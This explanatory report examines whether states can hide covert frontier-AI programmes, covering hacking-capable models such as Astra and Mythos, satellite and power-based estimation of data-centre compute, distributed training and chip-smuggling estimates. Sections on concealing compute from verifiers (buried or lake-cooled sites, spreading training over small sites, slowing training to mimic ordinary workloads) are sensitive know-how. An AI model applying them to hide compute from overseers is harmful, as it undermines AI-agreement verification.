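# Can a State Keep a Dangerous AI Capability Secret? Intelligence Collection and the Detection of Rival AI Programmes

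## What a state would have to hide, and from whom

A covert AI programme is a state's effort to develop or acquire artificial intelligence while hiding the effort's existence, scale or purpose from other states. Intelligence services have long searched for other secret programmes, especially those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and governments have begun to treat AI as comparably serious. Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Some of them can find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them. A state that secretly held such a model might read its rivals' communications or disable their networks before they thought to defend themselves. Whether the state could keep its programme secret depends on what traces the programme leaves and who is in a position to notice them.

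### Three different secrets

Discussions of "secret AI" often conflate several things a state might want to hide. A state may hide that a programme exists, let the programme be known but hide how capable the system is, or hide that it is using the system and against whom.

A state would have to hide its AI programme, what its models can do, and its use of them, and any one of these can leak without fully revealing the others. Suppose that a defence ministry has an unreleased model that breaks into computers. If a supplier mentions the ministry's unusually large order of chips to a friend, and a foreign intelligence service hears of it, the service learns that the ministry has an AI programme. It doesn't learn whether the model can get into a bank or only into a neglected web server, and it has no sign that anyone has used it. If the service instead hacks a mailbox and finds test results showing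 that an unnamed owner's model got into nineteen of twenty well-defended systems, it learns of the capability but not that the ministry has it. Or an electricity company might discover an intruder that works around the clock and tries hundreds of routes at once, and its engineers might conclude that an AI system is running the attack. They could not tell which government sent it, and they would have seen the model do only what this one network required, which may be far less than it can do.

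A state can lose each secret alone, but losing one can also reveal something about the others. An attack in progress proves that somebody has a working system and that the system is capable of at least that attack. A hall full of chips is much weaker evidence of what a model can do or whether it is in use, since the chips could be running a strong model, a weak one or weather forecasts. The consequences also depend on which secret is lost. A rival that learns of a programme can start to look harder. If it learns what the model can do, it can repair its own systems or hurry to build an equivalent. If it catches the model in use, it can throw the intruder out and perhaps retaliate.

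### What "dangerous" means in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades the company's models on biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and on the ability of AI to improve itself. The grades for hacking give a fairly exact idea of what a state might want to hide. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a model as "High" if it can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems through zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could repair them), or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

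On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them so that opening a file in the browser let the attacker run commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI also tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a program that runs code inside web browsers, and the model found and used two zero-days during the test.

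These are a company's findings about its own product, and it is less clear how much such abilities have changed outside the laboratory. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) observed that by September reports of software flaws had reached record levels, but nobody had yet seen a proportionate rise in attacks. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reported that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without the leading models. It also reported a security firm's claim that its own system had beaten Anthropic's Mythos, a restricted hacking-capable model, in several tests. The firm, Aisle, has a product to sell, and its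 claim predates Astra. If the claim is true, a secret model would give its owner a smaller lead than the grades suggest, and more states would already have something close to it.

### A spy chief's view of American models

On 13 September 2026, *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of China's internet regulator, posted an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and listed six risks, as translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig 2026). His ministry carries out counterintelligence and surveillance at home and abroad (Greitens 2025), so it is one of the services that would have to detect a foreign AI programme.

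Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, under the second of his six risks, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber attack and defence. In the Chinese passage, reproduced in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), he went on to claim that some countries and organisations can now find flaws quickly and in bulk, link them automatically into a path of attack and complete complex hacking tasks, and that this puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. As Martin pointed out, Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. He also did not discuss China's own cyber operations. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the state newspaper's English account, left out the models' names.

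What Chen wrote about the two models was already public, because their makers had announced them and advertised what they could do. Chen's claim about "some countries" is harder to establish. To infer what the American state can do from an American company's product, an analyst needs to know which agencies have the model, which version they have, and what they do with it. Company announcements do not settle these questions, and Chen offered no evidence on them.

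His article is also a political argument and should not be read as a leaked intelligence estimate. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* observed that Chen sees the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty and foreign threats; his first worry was fabricated rumours that turn the public against the Party, and he complained at length about export controls and closed-source software. Mint noted that Beijing was dismissing American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" in the weeks before talks between the two governments. Still, Chen's article contains practical instructions that fit a service worried about being surprised. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, he asked for better monitoring and early warning and for closer study of where AI development is heading. He also accused foreign intelligence agencies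 of using AI to sift Chinese data for state and commercial secrets.

### Making and running a frontier model

Building a model of this class takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, because ordinary processors are too slow. The processing power these chips provide is called "compute". Developers buy the chips from a small number of suppliers, and such large purchases produce orders, shipments and customs papers that many people handle. The chips then go into data centres, which need heavy electrical connections and cooling plant and can be photographed from above.

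Few people can train a competitive model, so a state that wants one has to recruit some of them or spend years teaching its own researchers. Existing experts have published papers, and their former colleagues notice when they stop answering messages.

Training begins with a network of numbers set more or less at random. Software feeds the network a huge body of text in small fragments and has it predict each next one, then compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve it. After weeks or months of this, the network has learned a great deal about language, programming and the world. A further stage, reinforcement learning, gives the model tasks with a checkable result, such as repairing a program or getting into a practice computer, and strengthens the approaches that succeed. Both stages run large numbers of chips, which turn electricity into heat.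 Developers also test the model as they go, and the scores end up in reports and messages. The page of results in the invented example could have been produced this way.

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored as a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized portable disk.

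Running the model also takes chips, though a single copy needs only a tiny fraction of what training took. A ministry that wanted to search every important network in a rival country would need many more, because it would run thousands of copies at once. It could spread the copies over many sites, which would make them harder to spot than one big training centre. But an attacking copy has to exchange traffic with its target, which leaves evidence on other people's machines, where the ministry cannot remove it.

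### Imagery, signals, people and open sources

Intelligence services have several ways to pick up these traces. Imagery means pictures taken from satellites or aircraft in visible light, infrared or radar. It works well for observing construction sites and power lines. Analysts can also use it to measure a data centre, but they cannot tell whether the computers inside are training a hacking model or serving video. Signals intelligence comes from intercepting communications or breaking into computer systems. It can include internal messages, test scores and even the model's weights, so it gives the most direct evidence of how capable a system is.

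A human source is a person with inside access who passes information to an intelligence service. Such a person can explain what a programme is for, which photographs and invoices often don't show, but may also exaggerate, misunderstand or work for the other side. Open sources are anything the public can lawfully read or buy, such as scientific papers, job advertisements, planning applications, court records and company announcements. They usually supplied only a small part of the evidence about classic weapons programmes, but they currently supply most of it for AI because of who builds the models.

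### Private developers, and what a state can take from them

In the classic case, the state owned the weapons laboratory, paid everyone in it and sold the product to nobody. Outsiders learned about the work mostly against the state's will. Private firms build most frontier AI models, sell access to them and write about them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had reached that conclusion the night before. The announcement also listed new security measures, including stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights. Three weeks later, the company restarted a large training run that it had held back, and it published the date. A foreign intelligence service might need years to learn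 as much about a government laboratory.

However, a firm chooses what to publish, and most customers get a weaker version than the one it tests. OpenAI's headline results for Astra came from a setting with fewer restrictions than the ordinary product. A government with privileged access can therefore have capabilities that the public cannot test, without building anything itself.

Anthropic's Mythos shows how the three secrets can become known separately when the owner is a company. A misconfigured system accidentally revealed the model's existence by exposing a draft blog post about it before its announcement, according to China Electronics News (2026). On 7 April 2026 Anthropic presented the model and made strong claims for its hacking ability, but withheld it from general release. It shared a preview with a group of firms that would use it to find and repair flaws, an arrangement that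 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* describes as an elite consortium. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that about 40 organisations had access, of which Anthropic named only 12. One of Axios' unnamed sources said the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was among the rest, and two said it was using the model.

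Axios reported the NSA's use of Mythos on 19 April, twelve days after the announcement. The agency did not comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). If the report is right, an intelligence service failed to hide for two weeks that it was a customer, though what it did with the model stayed hidden. Other customers were mostly scanning their own systems for flaws, but a foreign analyst could infer very little from that about what the NSA was doing.

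A state that buys access to a model also has to hide from the developer. When a model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can inspect what customers ask of it, and Anthropic has published accounts of hackers it caught this way. A ministry that rents a model for a secret operation must trust the developer and its staff unless it can get a copy to run on its own computers.

A government may try compulsion instead. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive until the end of the week to grant the military unfettered use of its model. Otherwise he would either cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk", or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). *What the Defense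 Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that whether the law reaches that far depends on what exactly the government demands. The department cut ties. The timing matters more for secrecy than the law does, because Hegseth made the threat in a closed meeting on a Tuesday and Axios published it the same day.

Something similar happened in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but Anthropic shut off all access to its two newest models that evening and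 said why. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) was online within hours. A firm with paying customers cannot quietly withdraw its product. These cases may mislead, because they would not include an arrangement between a government and a willing company that never leaked. They also come from a country with a free press and a company in open dispute with its government. A state with more control over its firms and newspapers would probably keep such a secret better.

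Theft leaves less evidence. *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that unauthorised users reached Mythos through a contractor. It describes access to the model, not copying of the weights. A thief who did copy the weights could run the model on his own chips, where the developer could not monitor it, and would not need the research team or the data centre that produced it. Open-weight models require no theft, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and a ministry could privately train one further for its own purposes. But a state that wants a model better than anything it can buy, seize, steal or download has to train its own, and for that it needs a very large data centre.

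## Finding data centres from imagery, heat and power use

A data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide, and private researchers already find and measure such sites with commercial satellite pictures and public records. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of them, and its *Methodology* explains how the group gets from a news report to a count of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines the pictures more closely. The two sources are not fully independent, because the Federation's author had worked on Epoch's database. An intelligence service has better satellites and can steal records that Epoch must wait for somebody to publish, so a capable government could do at least roughly as well as Epoch.

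### Choosing where to look

Analysts usually have a lead before they look at satellite images. Epoch takes most of its leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers scanned images of the county until they saw a large patch of freshly cleared land. They zoomed in and saw buildings that matched an Amazon site they had already studied in Indiana. A search for one site can also turn up others. While looking for Meta's Prometheus centre in Ohio, the researchers found Amazon and Microsoft buildings in the same business park.

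Permits narrow the search further. Data centres keep backup diesel generators, and because these pollute, American operators normally need a permit that gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. The application often includes blueprints, an address and the owner's name. Grid operators sometimes disclose large new connections too.

A covert programme would not publish records of its data centres. The Federation of American Scientists judges satellite images a poor substitute for such records, because the buildings can look too generic for an analyst to pick out without a lead. A foreign intelligence service would therefore want unpublished information, such as a utility's connection records, before deciding where to point a satellite.

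### Reading the building

Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers an area ten metres across, show land clearing and new roofs. Analysts buy sharper pictures, at 50 centimetres or better, to identify equipment. They look for cooling units beside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation, where high-voltage power enters the site. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Foundations photographed before the roof goes on may show how many rows of computer racks the owner plans to install.

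From May 2024, the Federation used images to track a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project, the images showed only two fenced construction yards and some storage units, and nobody could have identified the site as a data centre. Khazna declared the steel structures complete on 21 April 2025, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the metal supports seem to have neared completion only around August. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but the images also showed that its original opening date was unrealistic.

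By April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane had shown 35 gas turbines at Colossus, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The company had permission for 15 at the time. The Federation also estimated that one substation could supply about 150 MW, because it was the same size as a neighbouring one whose capacity the local utility had published. The utility later announced 150 MW of extra supply.

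### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that chips consume ends up as heat, so the size of the cooling plant is a guide to the size of the computers. Epoch used manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products to work out how capacity varies with visible features, such as the number and diameter of the fans. An analyst counts the units and calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

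IT power is what the servers and their network equipment draw. The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To get the whole facility's peak demand, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most other companies.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW based on these details. A permit document lists how much water the towers can handle, and the standard conversion from that flow gives almost exactly the same capacity.

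The number of chips then follows from the power:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the ordinary processors, memory and networking that surround each AI chip. To compare different chips, Epoch converts the result into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing performance. But satellite images can't show which chips are in the racks, so unless the owner has disclosed the type, Epoch infers it from what that company was buying about three months before the building opened.

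Epoch estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Its cooling model produced figures between 77% and 118% of other available estimates, but Epoch had tuned the model on the same cases, so this comparison overstates its accuracy. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch first estimated the power of Microsoft's Fairwater centre in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of its size, because its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

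### How well the method works in China

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the database covered 13 sites in November 2025, all of them American. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute. In December Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total, which Epoch estimates from chip sales. If the 46% estimate is right, more than half of the world's AI compute is in buildings that Epoch has not identified. Many of these are probably small or poorly documented sites that no one is trying to hide.

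Only three of the 86 sites were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of Epoch's data, attributes the low count to what open sources can verify and warns against reading the data as a map of where the compute is. China's large commercial centres are hardly secret. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, advertises itself as "fertile land for tokens", and Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) names Alibaba, Huawei, Apple and DeepSeek among the companies with computing infrastructure there.

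Epoch AI has published estimates for several Chinese sites, including *Huawei Horinger*, *Alibaba Zhangbei* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The table compares them with Epoch AI's estimates for an American site, *Google Omaha*. The last column shows compute divided by power.

| Site | IT power | Estimated compute | Chips Epoch infers | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | about 480 |
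| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 H100e | Nvidia H20 | about 190 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | Huawei Ascend 910C | about 560 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e | several generations of Google TPU | about 840 |

Horinger and Zhangbei draw almost the same power, but Epoch estimates that Horinger has two and a half times the compute. The difference comes entirely from Epoch's judgement about which chips each company installed. If Alibaba had filled Zhangbei with chips better than the H20, satellite images would still show the same building and fans.

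There is also less supporting evidence for Chinese sites. Epoch used regulatory filings for Omaha but lists none for the three Chinese sites. Chinese operators often enclose their substations in plain rectangular buildings, so analysts can identify them only by their cables. Epoch can say only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips at the Ulanqab centre. The method can therefore show roughly how large a known Chinese site is, but an estimate of its compute could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

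### Heat and electricity

Once a data centre is finished, daylight pictures of it change very little. Cars in the car park show that staff are present but not that the computers are running. Thermal infrared cameras, which record heat, might help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that a working centre may stay within a narrow temperature range day and night because its chips and cooling run constantly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers infrared particularly promising for detecting visually concealed sites.

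Thermal imaging is still only expected to help find data centres. The Federation of American Scientists left it to future research, but noted that HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched on 30 March 2026, can resolve heat down to 3.5 metres, which should be enough to show individual buildings. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to check whether a centre has started up, but a foreign intelligence service could not easily fly a drone over a guarded site. Many industrial sites also give off heat, so a warm building is weak evidence of a data centre unless there is another reason to suspect it.

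Electricity records could give a better measure of activity. Wasil and colleagues describe getting them by stealing data from the grid operator or by placing devices on the grid to measure activity. An analyst could then convert a site's energy use into a rough estimate of its computation, though the estimate would probably be accurate enough to detect only a large operation.

National electricity statistics would not help to find a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 GW is about 2.5% of China's power generation, so a one-gigawatt centre would be less than 0.1%. The useful records are those for a particular line or substation, and even these may not fully cover some centres. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) includes an aerial photograph of a wind and solar station built as part of a project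 to supply the Horinger data centres. Such a supply might be missing from ordinary grid records, but the turbines and panels are easy to photograph.

### How much power a secret cluster would need

Suppose a state wants to hide a cluster of 500,000 H100 chips. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, so 500,000 would need about 650 MW. That figure is based on Nvidia's server specifications and excludes the rest of the building. Epoch's allowances of 14% for other computing equipment and a further 20% to 40% for cooling and losses bring the site's total to roughly 890 to 1,040 MW. The world's largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch put at about 946 MW in September 2026. The secret cluster would therefore be among the largest computing sites in the world, and a state would struggle to pass it off as a minor facility.

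A cluster with the same compute would need less power as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. After three years the gain is about 4.1 (1.6³), and the servers would need only about 160 MW, about a sixth of the power of Colossus 2. Naval reactors could supply that, since Scher and Thiergart put their electrical output at tens to low hundreds of megawatts each. A state with experience of building such reactors could power the cluster without a large grid connection, although it would have to get rid of the reactor's heat as well as the computers'.

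The saving depends on having the newest chips. At the ratios in the table, 500,000 H100e of Huawei chips would need about 1,050 MW of IT power at Horinger's efficiency and about 900 MW at Ulanqab's. Epoch's projection for Google Omaha in 2028 implies about 220 MW for the same compute. A covert Chinese programme would have to hide a site on the scale of Colossus 2 if it relied on domestic chips, but could build a far smaller one with smuggled foreign chips.

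Training methods are also improving, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If both trends held, a model that takes 650 MW to train now would take about 6 MW in three years. But the compute used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, so by then the small site would produce a model well behind the frontier. A state that wants to match its rivals therefore has to keep building large sites, while one that wants only a capability that is dangerous today can wait until a much smaller site is enough, provided its targets have not repaired their systems by then.

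### Sites that would not stand out

A government could also put the computers where outsiders cannot count the cooling fans. Wasil and colleagues mention underground construction, cooling that discharges heat into a large body of water, and a data centre inside a power station, where heavy electrical equipment is normal. Intelligence services already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, but Scher and Thiergart think these may not distinguish a data centre from other buried structures. A military base would also help hide a data centre because fences and guards are expected there.

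A data centre that generates power on site leaves less evidence in grid records, but its generating equipment is usually visible. The turbines at Colossus had exhaust stacks and air filters that an analyst could count from above.

A secret project in an ordinary cloud data centre might attract less attention than any of these. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external cooling, so Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover it, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. For now, a ministry could rent or take over part of a known data centre. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large and hyperscale data centres in China in 2023, too many for a foreign service to watch them all closely.

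### Spreading the training over many sites

A state might avoid building one giant site by spreading training across several smaller ones. In the simplest form of distributed training, each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites then exchange and combine their adjustments to the model, so that all the copies stay the same. If the links between sites are slow, the chips sit idle while they wait for these exchanges. Exchanging adjustments less often reduces the traffic but can make the training less effective.

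Google has already trained leading models, including Gemini Ultra, across several data centres. Its engineers reported that the company's network was fast enough for the usual method, in which all sites stay synchronised. Scher and Thiergart cite outside estimates that the Gemini Ultra run used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips. They also cite research that considerably reduces traffic between sites, though mostly in small academic experiments. Google's case shows that training does not require a single building, but Google had a private network built for the purpose and no need to hide it.

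Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites of 5,000 chips. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to help anyone find a secret site. They add that a state would gladly pay 30% more to train this way, a figure they assumed for illustration. Solid public measurements at this scale are scarce. Introl's *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network*, a vendor's blog post, repeats a claim that a Chinese network spanning 1,243 miles achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That would mean almost no efficiency is lost by distributing training, but the claim deserves little weight until someone independent measures a large training run on the network.

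Twenty small sites would leave other traces. Each would need staff, deliveries and fast links to the others, so more people would know that something was there. Together, the sites would still need the same 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a government should concentrate on tracking chips, which come from a few factories, and search for data centres as a supplement.

### The claim about Beijing Military City

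The best-known suggestion of a hidden Chinese site comes from Joe Webster's newsletter post *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, but he presents the post as his personal opinion. The Financial Times had reported in January 2025 on a huge military construction site southwest of Beijing, and Webster proposed that it "may partially or even primarily" serve as cover for an AI campus.

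The images behind the newspaper's report show a construction site of about 1,500 acres. Global Construction Review's *China building ‘doomsday fortress’ 10 times bigger than Pentagon* mentions excavations and more than 100 cranes. Renny Babiarz, a former American imagery analyst, saw signs of several possible underground facilities linked by passages, but told the newspaper that a full assessment needed more information, Taiwan News reported. According to AsiaNews (2025), American intelligence expects the site to become a wartime command centre with bunkers for the leadership.

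None of these accounts describes rows of chillers, a large new substation or any other sign of a data centre. Webster himself writes that he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there in what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. He bases his case on the site's space, security and nearby lake, which could absorb heat. Many military sites have the same advantages. He adds that China would try to conceal any evidence. This is true, but it means finding nothing cannot count against his theory.

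Webster also assumes that a serious programme needs one enormous campus, because distance slows communication between chips. If Scher and Thiergart are right about distributed training, a state hiding a programme has less reason to concentrate its chips at a site that foreign analysts are already photographing. Webster's idea is speculation, but it would be more plausible if the site had a power connection far larger than a command centre needs, or a large system for drawing and returning lake water.

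### A known building with an unknown use

Learning what a data centre is used for may be harder for an intelligence service than finding it, because pictures cannot show what the computers inside are doing. Electricity use narrows the possibilities only slightly. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre draws 60% to 80% of its capacity on average, so a reading close to zero would suggest that the centre is idle, while a normal one would fit almost any kind of work.

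Researchers have used detailed measurements of the machines, such as power draw and network traffic, to distinguish some workloads. Scher and Thiergart warn that no operator was trying to fool the researchers in those experiments. A state could slow its training to imitate ordinary service. A rival would also need instruments inside the building to take such measurements.

Epoch AI often cannot establish who uses a data centre, because AI companies rent computing under private contracts. Google owns the chips at the Omaha site and regulators hold filings on it, but Epoch still lists Google DeepMind's use of the site as speculative.

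## Counting chips, and how many could go missing

A secret data centre is useless without chips, and almost every advanced AI chip comes from one of a few suppliers. A foreign government can therefore look for a covert programme by estimating how many chips a country has acquired and subtracting those it can locate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about a proposed US–China agreement on AI, gives Nvidia and Huawei as examples of the few companies that design such chips. It lists TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few that can manufacture them. For one country, the calculation is:

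Unaccounted-for chips = chips made at home + chips imported − chips exported or scrapped − chips at known sites

The same subtraction works for a company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, but they could also be in a warehouse or with another lawful buyer.

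The remainder is less reliable for a whole country because it is a small difference between large estimates. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3% of the world's stock. Overestimating world production by 3% would therefore add about as many missing chips to the count as smugglers had actually moved.

Even so, counting can reveal a programme whose buildings nobody has found. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce international AI agreements, concludes that outsiders could find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody tried to hide them. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) If a state did try to hide them, outsiders could not rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. A stock of 500,000 H100e would fit into five sites of 100,000 each. The state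 would still have to get the chips, however many sites it used.

### Where the count leaks

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China and has refused most applications. Smugglers get around this by having a company in another country buy the chips as if for its own use. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Chinese sellers have told reporters that they work with several distributors and with shell companies abroad, and relabel shipments as tea or toys (CNAS, 2025). An analyst who relied on Nvidia's customer list would put these chips in the wrong country.

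American authorities have secretly placed location trackers in some chip shipments, according to two unnamed people cited in OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. They did this only for shipments already under investigation. Trackers can show where a suspicious order goes, but they can't measure how many other orders were diverted without raising suspicion.

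Once the chips are in China, selling them is legal, so sellers advertise. Epoch AI cites a July 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 distributors online, and a New York Times investigation a month later that found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

A Chinese customer can also rent chips that never enter China. American rules generally allow this if the customer is not on a sanctions list and the use is not prohibited. A count would correctly place the chips in Malaysia, for example, but would not show that a ministry was using them through a private company. The cloud provider might notice, though, and its government could demand the records, so a state would probably not choose rented chips for its most secret work.

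Chips made in China need no smuggler at all. Huawei relies mainly on SMIC to make its AI chips, and has put tens of thousands of silicon wafers through SMIC's factories for the purpose, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. Outsiders have to estimate the output:

Usable chips = wafers processed × chips per wafer × share that work

If an analyst assumes that 30% of the chips work when 60% actually do, the estimate of working chips will be half the true number. It can also be unclear where one factory ends and another begins. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC plants that operate as one, with an automated track carrying wafers between them, although American regulators treat them as separate and restrict only one. A government could take chips for a covert programme straight from such a plant without creating a foreign sales record.

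### Smuggling estimated from both ends

A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI estimated the smuggled total separately at each of these points, and the two estimates should roughly agree if both are right.

The first estimate counts chips at diversion, the point at which they leave lawful channels. Epoch AI built a database of cases from indictments and investigative journalism in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The 12 cases range from a college student with six chips to the server maker Supermicro, and total about 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s.

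Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that compute, and both figures are uncertain. American prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. The prosecutors state explicitly only that $510 million worth arrived, but other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half of the total did. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth were diverted to China. For Megaspeed, it used a range from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips. It then reduced the total to account for false or exaggerated reports, assuming that about 80% of the reporting was accurate, and increased it to account for undetected smuggling.

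The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each resells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers. It assumed that most sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, but allowed up to 40,000 for April to July 2025, when the US government had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with the export rules. One seller reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in those months. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find, and raised the estimate to cover the rest.

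| Estimate of compute smuggled to China through 2025 | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale | 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The median would be about a third of China's AI compute, and about as much as xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. Epoch AI attributes 159,000 H100e of the total to 2024 and 480,000 to 2025. The number of chips grew by only about two-thirds, but many of the 2025 chips were Nvidia's newer and much faster B200s and B300s.

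The two methods agree, which is encouraging, but they share some evidence. Several cases appear in both, and much of the material came from the same newspapers. Epoch AI combined the estimates by averaging simulated results from each. This narrows the interval because an error in one estimate can offset an error in the other. If the errors have a common cause, they will not offset each other, and the combined interval is too narrow.

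Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at CNAS estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100e in total. Epoch AI also based its resale model on the CNAS one, so the three estimates are not independent.

### The detection rate

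Most of the uncertainty about diversion comes from the share of smuggling that investigators and reporters have detected, which nobody can observe. Epoch AI used a median of about 25% with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. It based this guess partly on detection rates that it puts at 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments by the same people.

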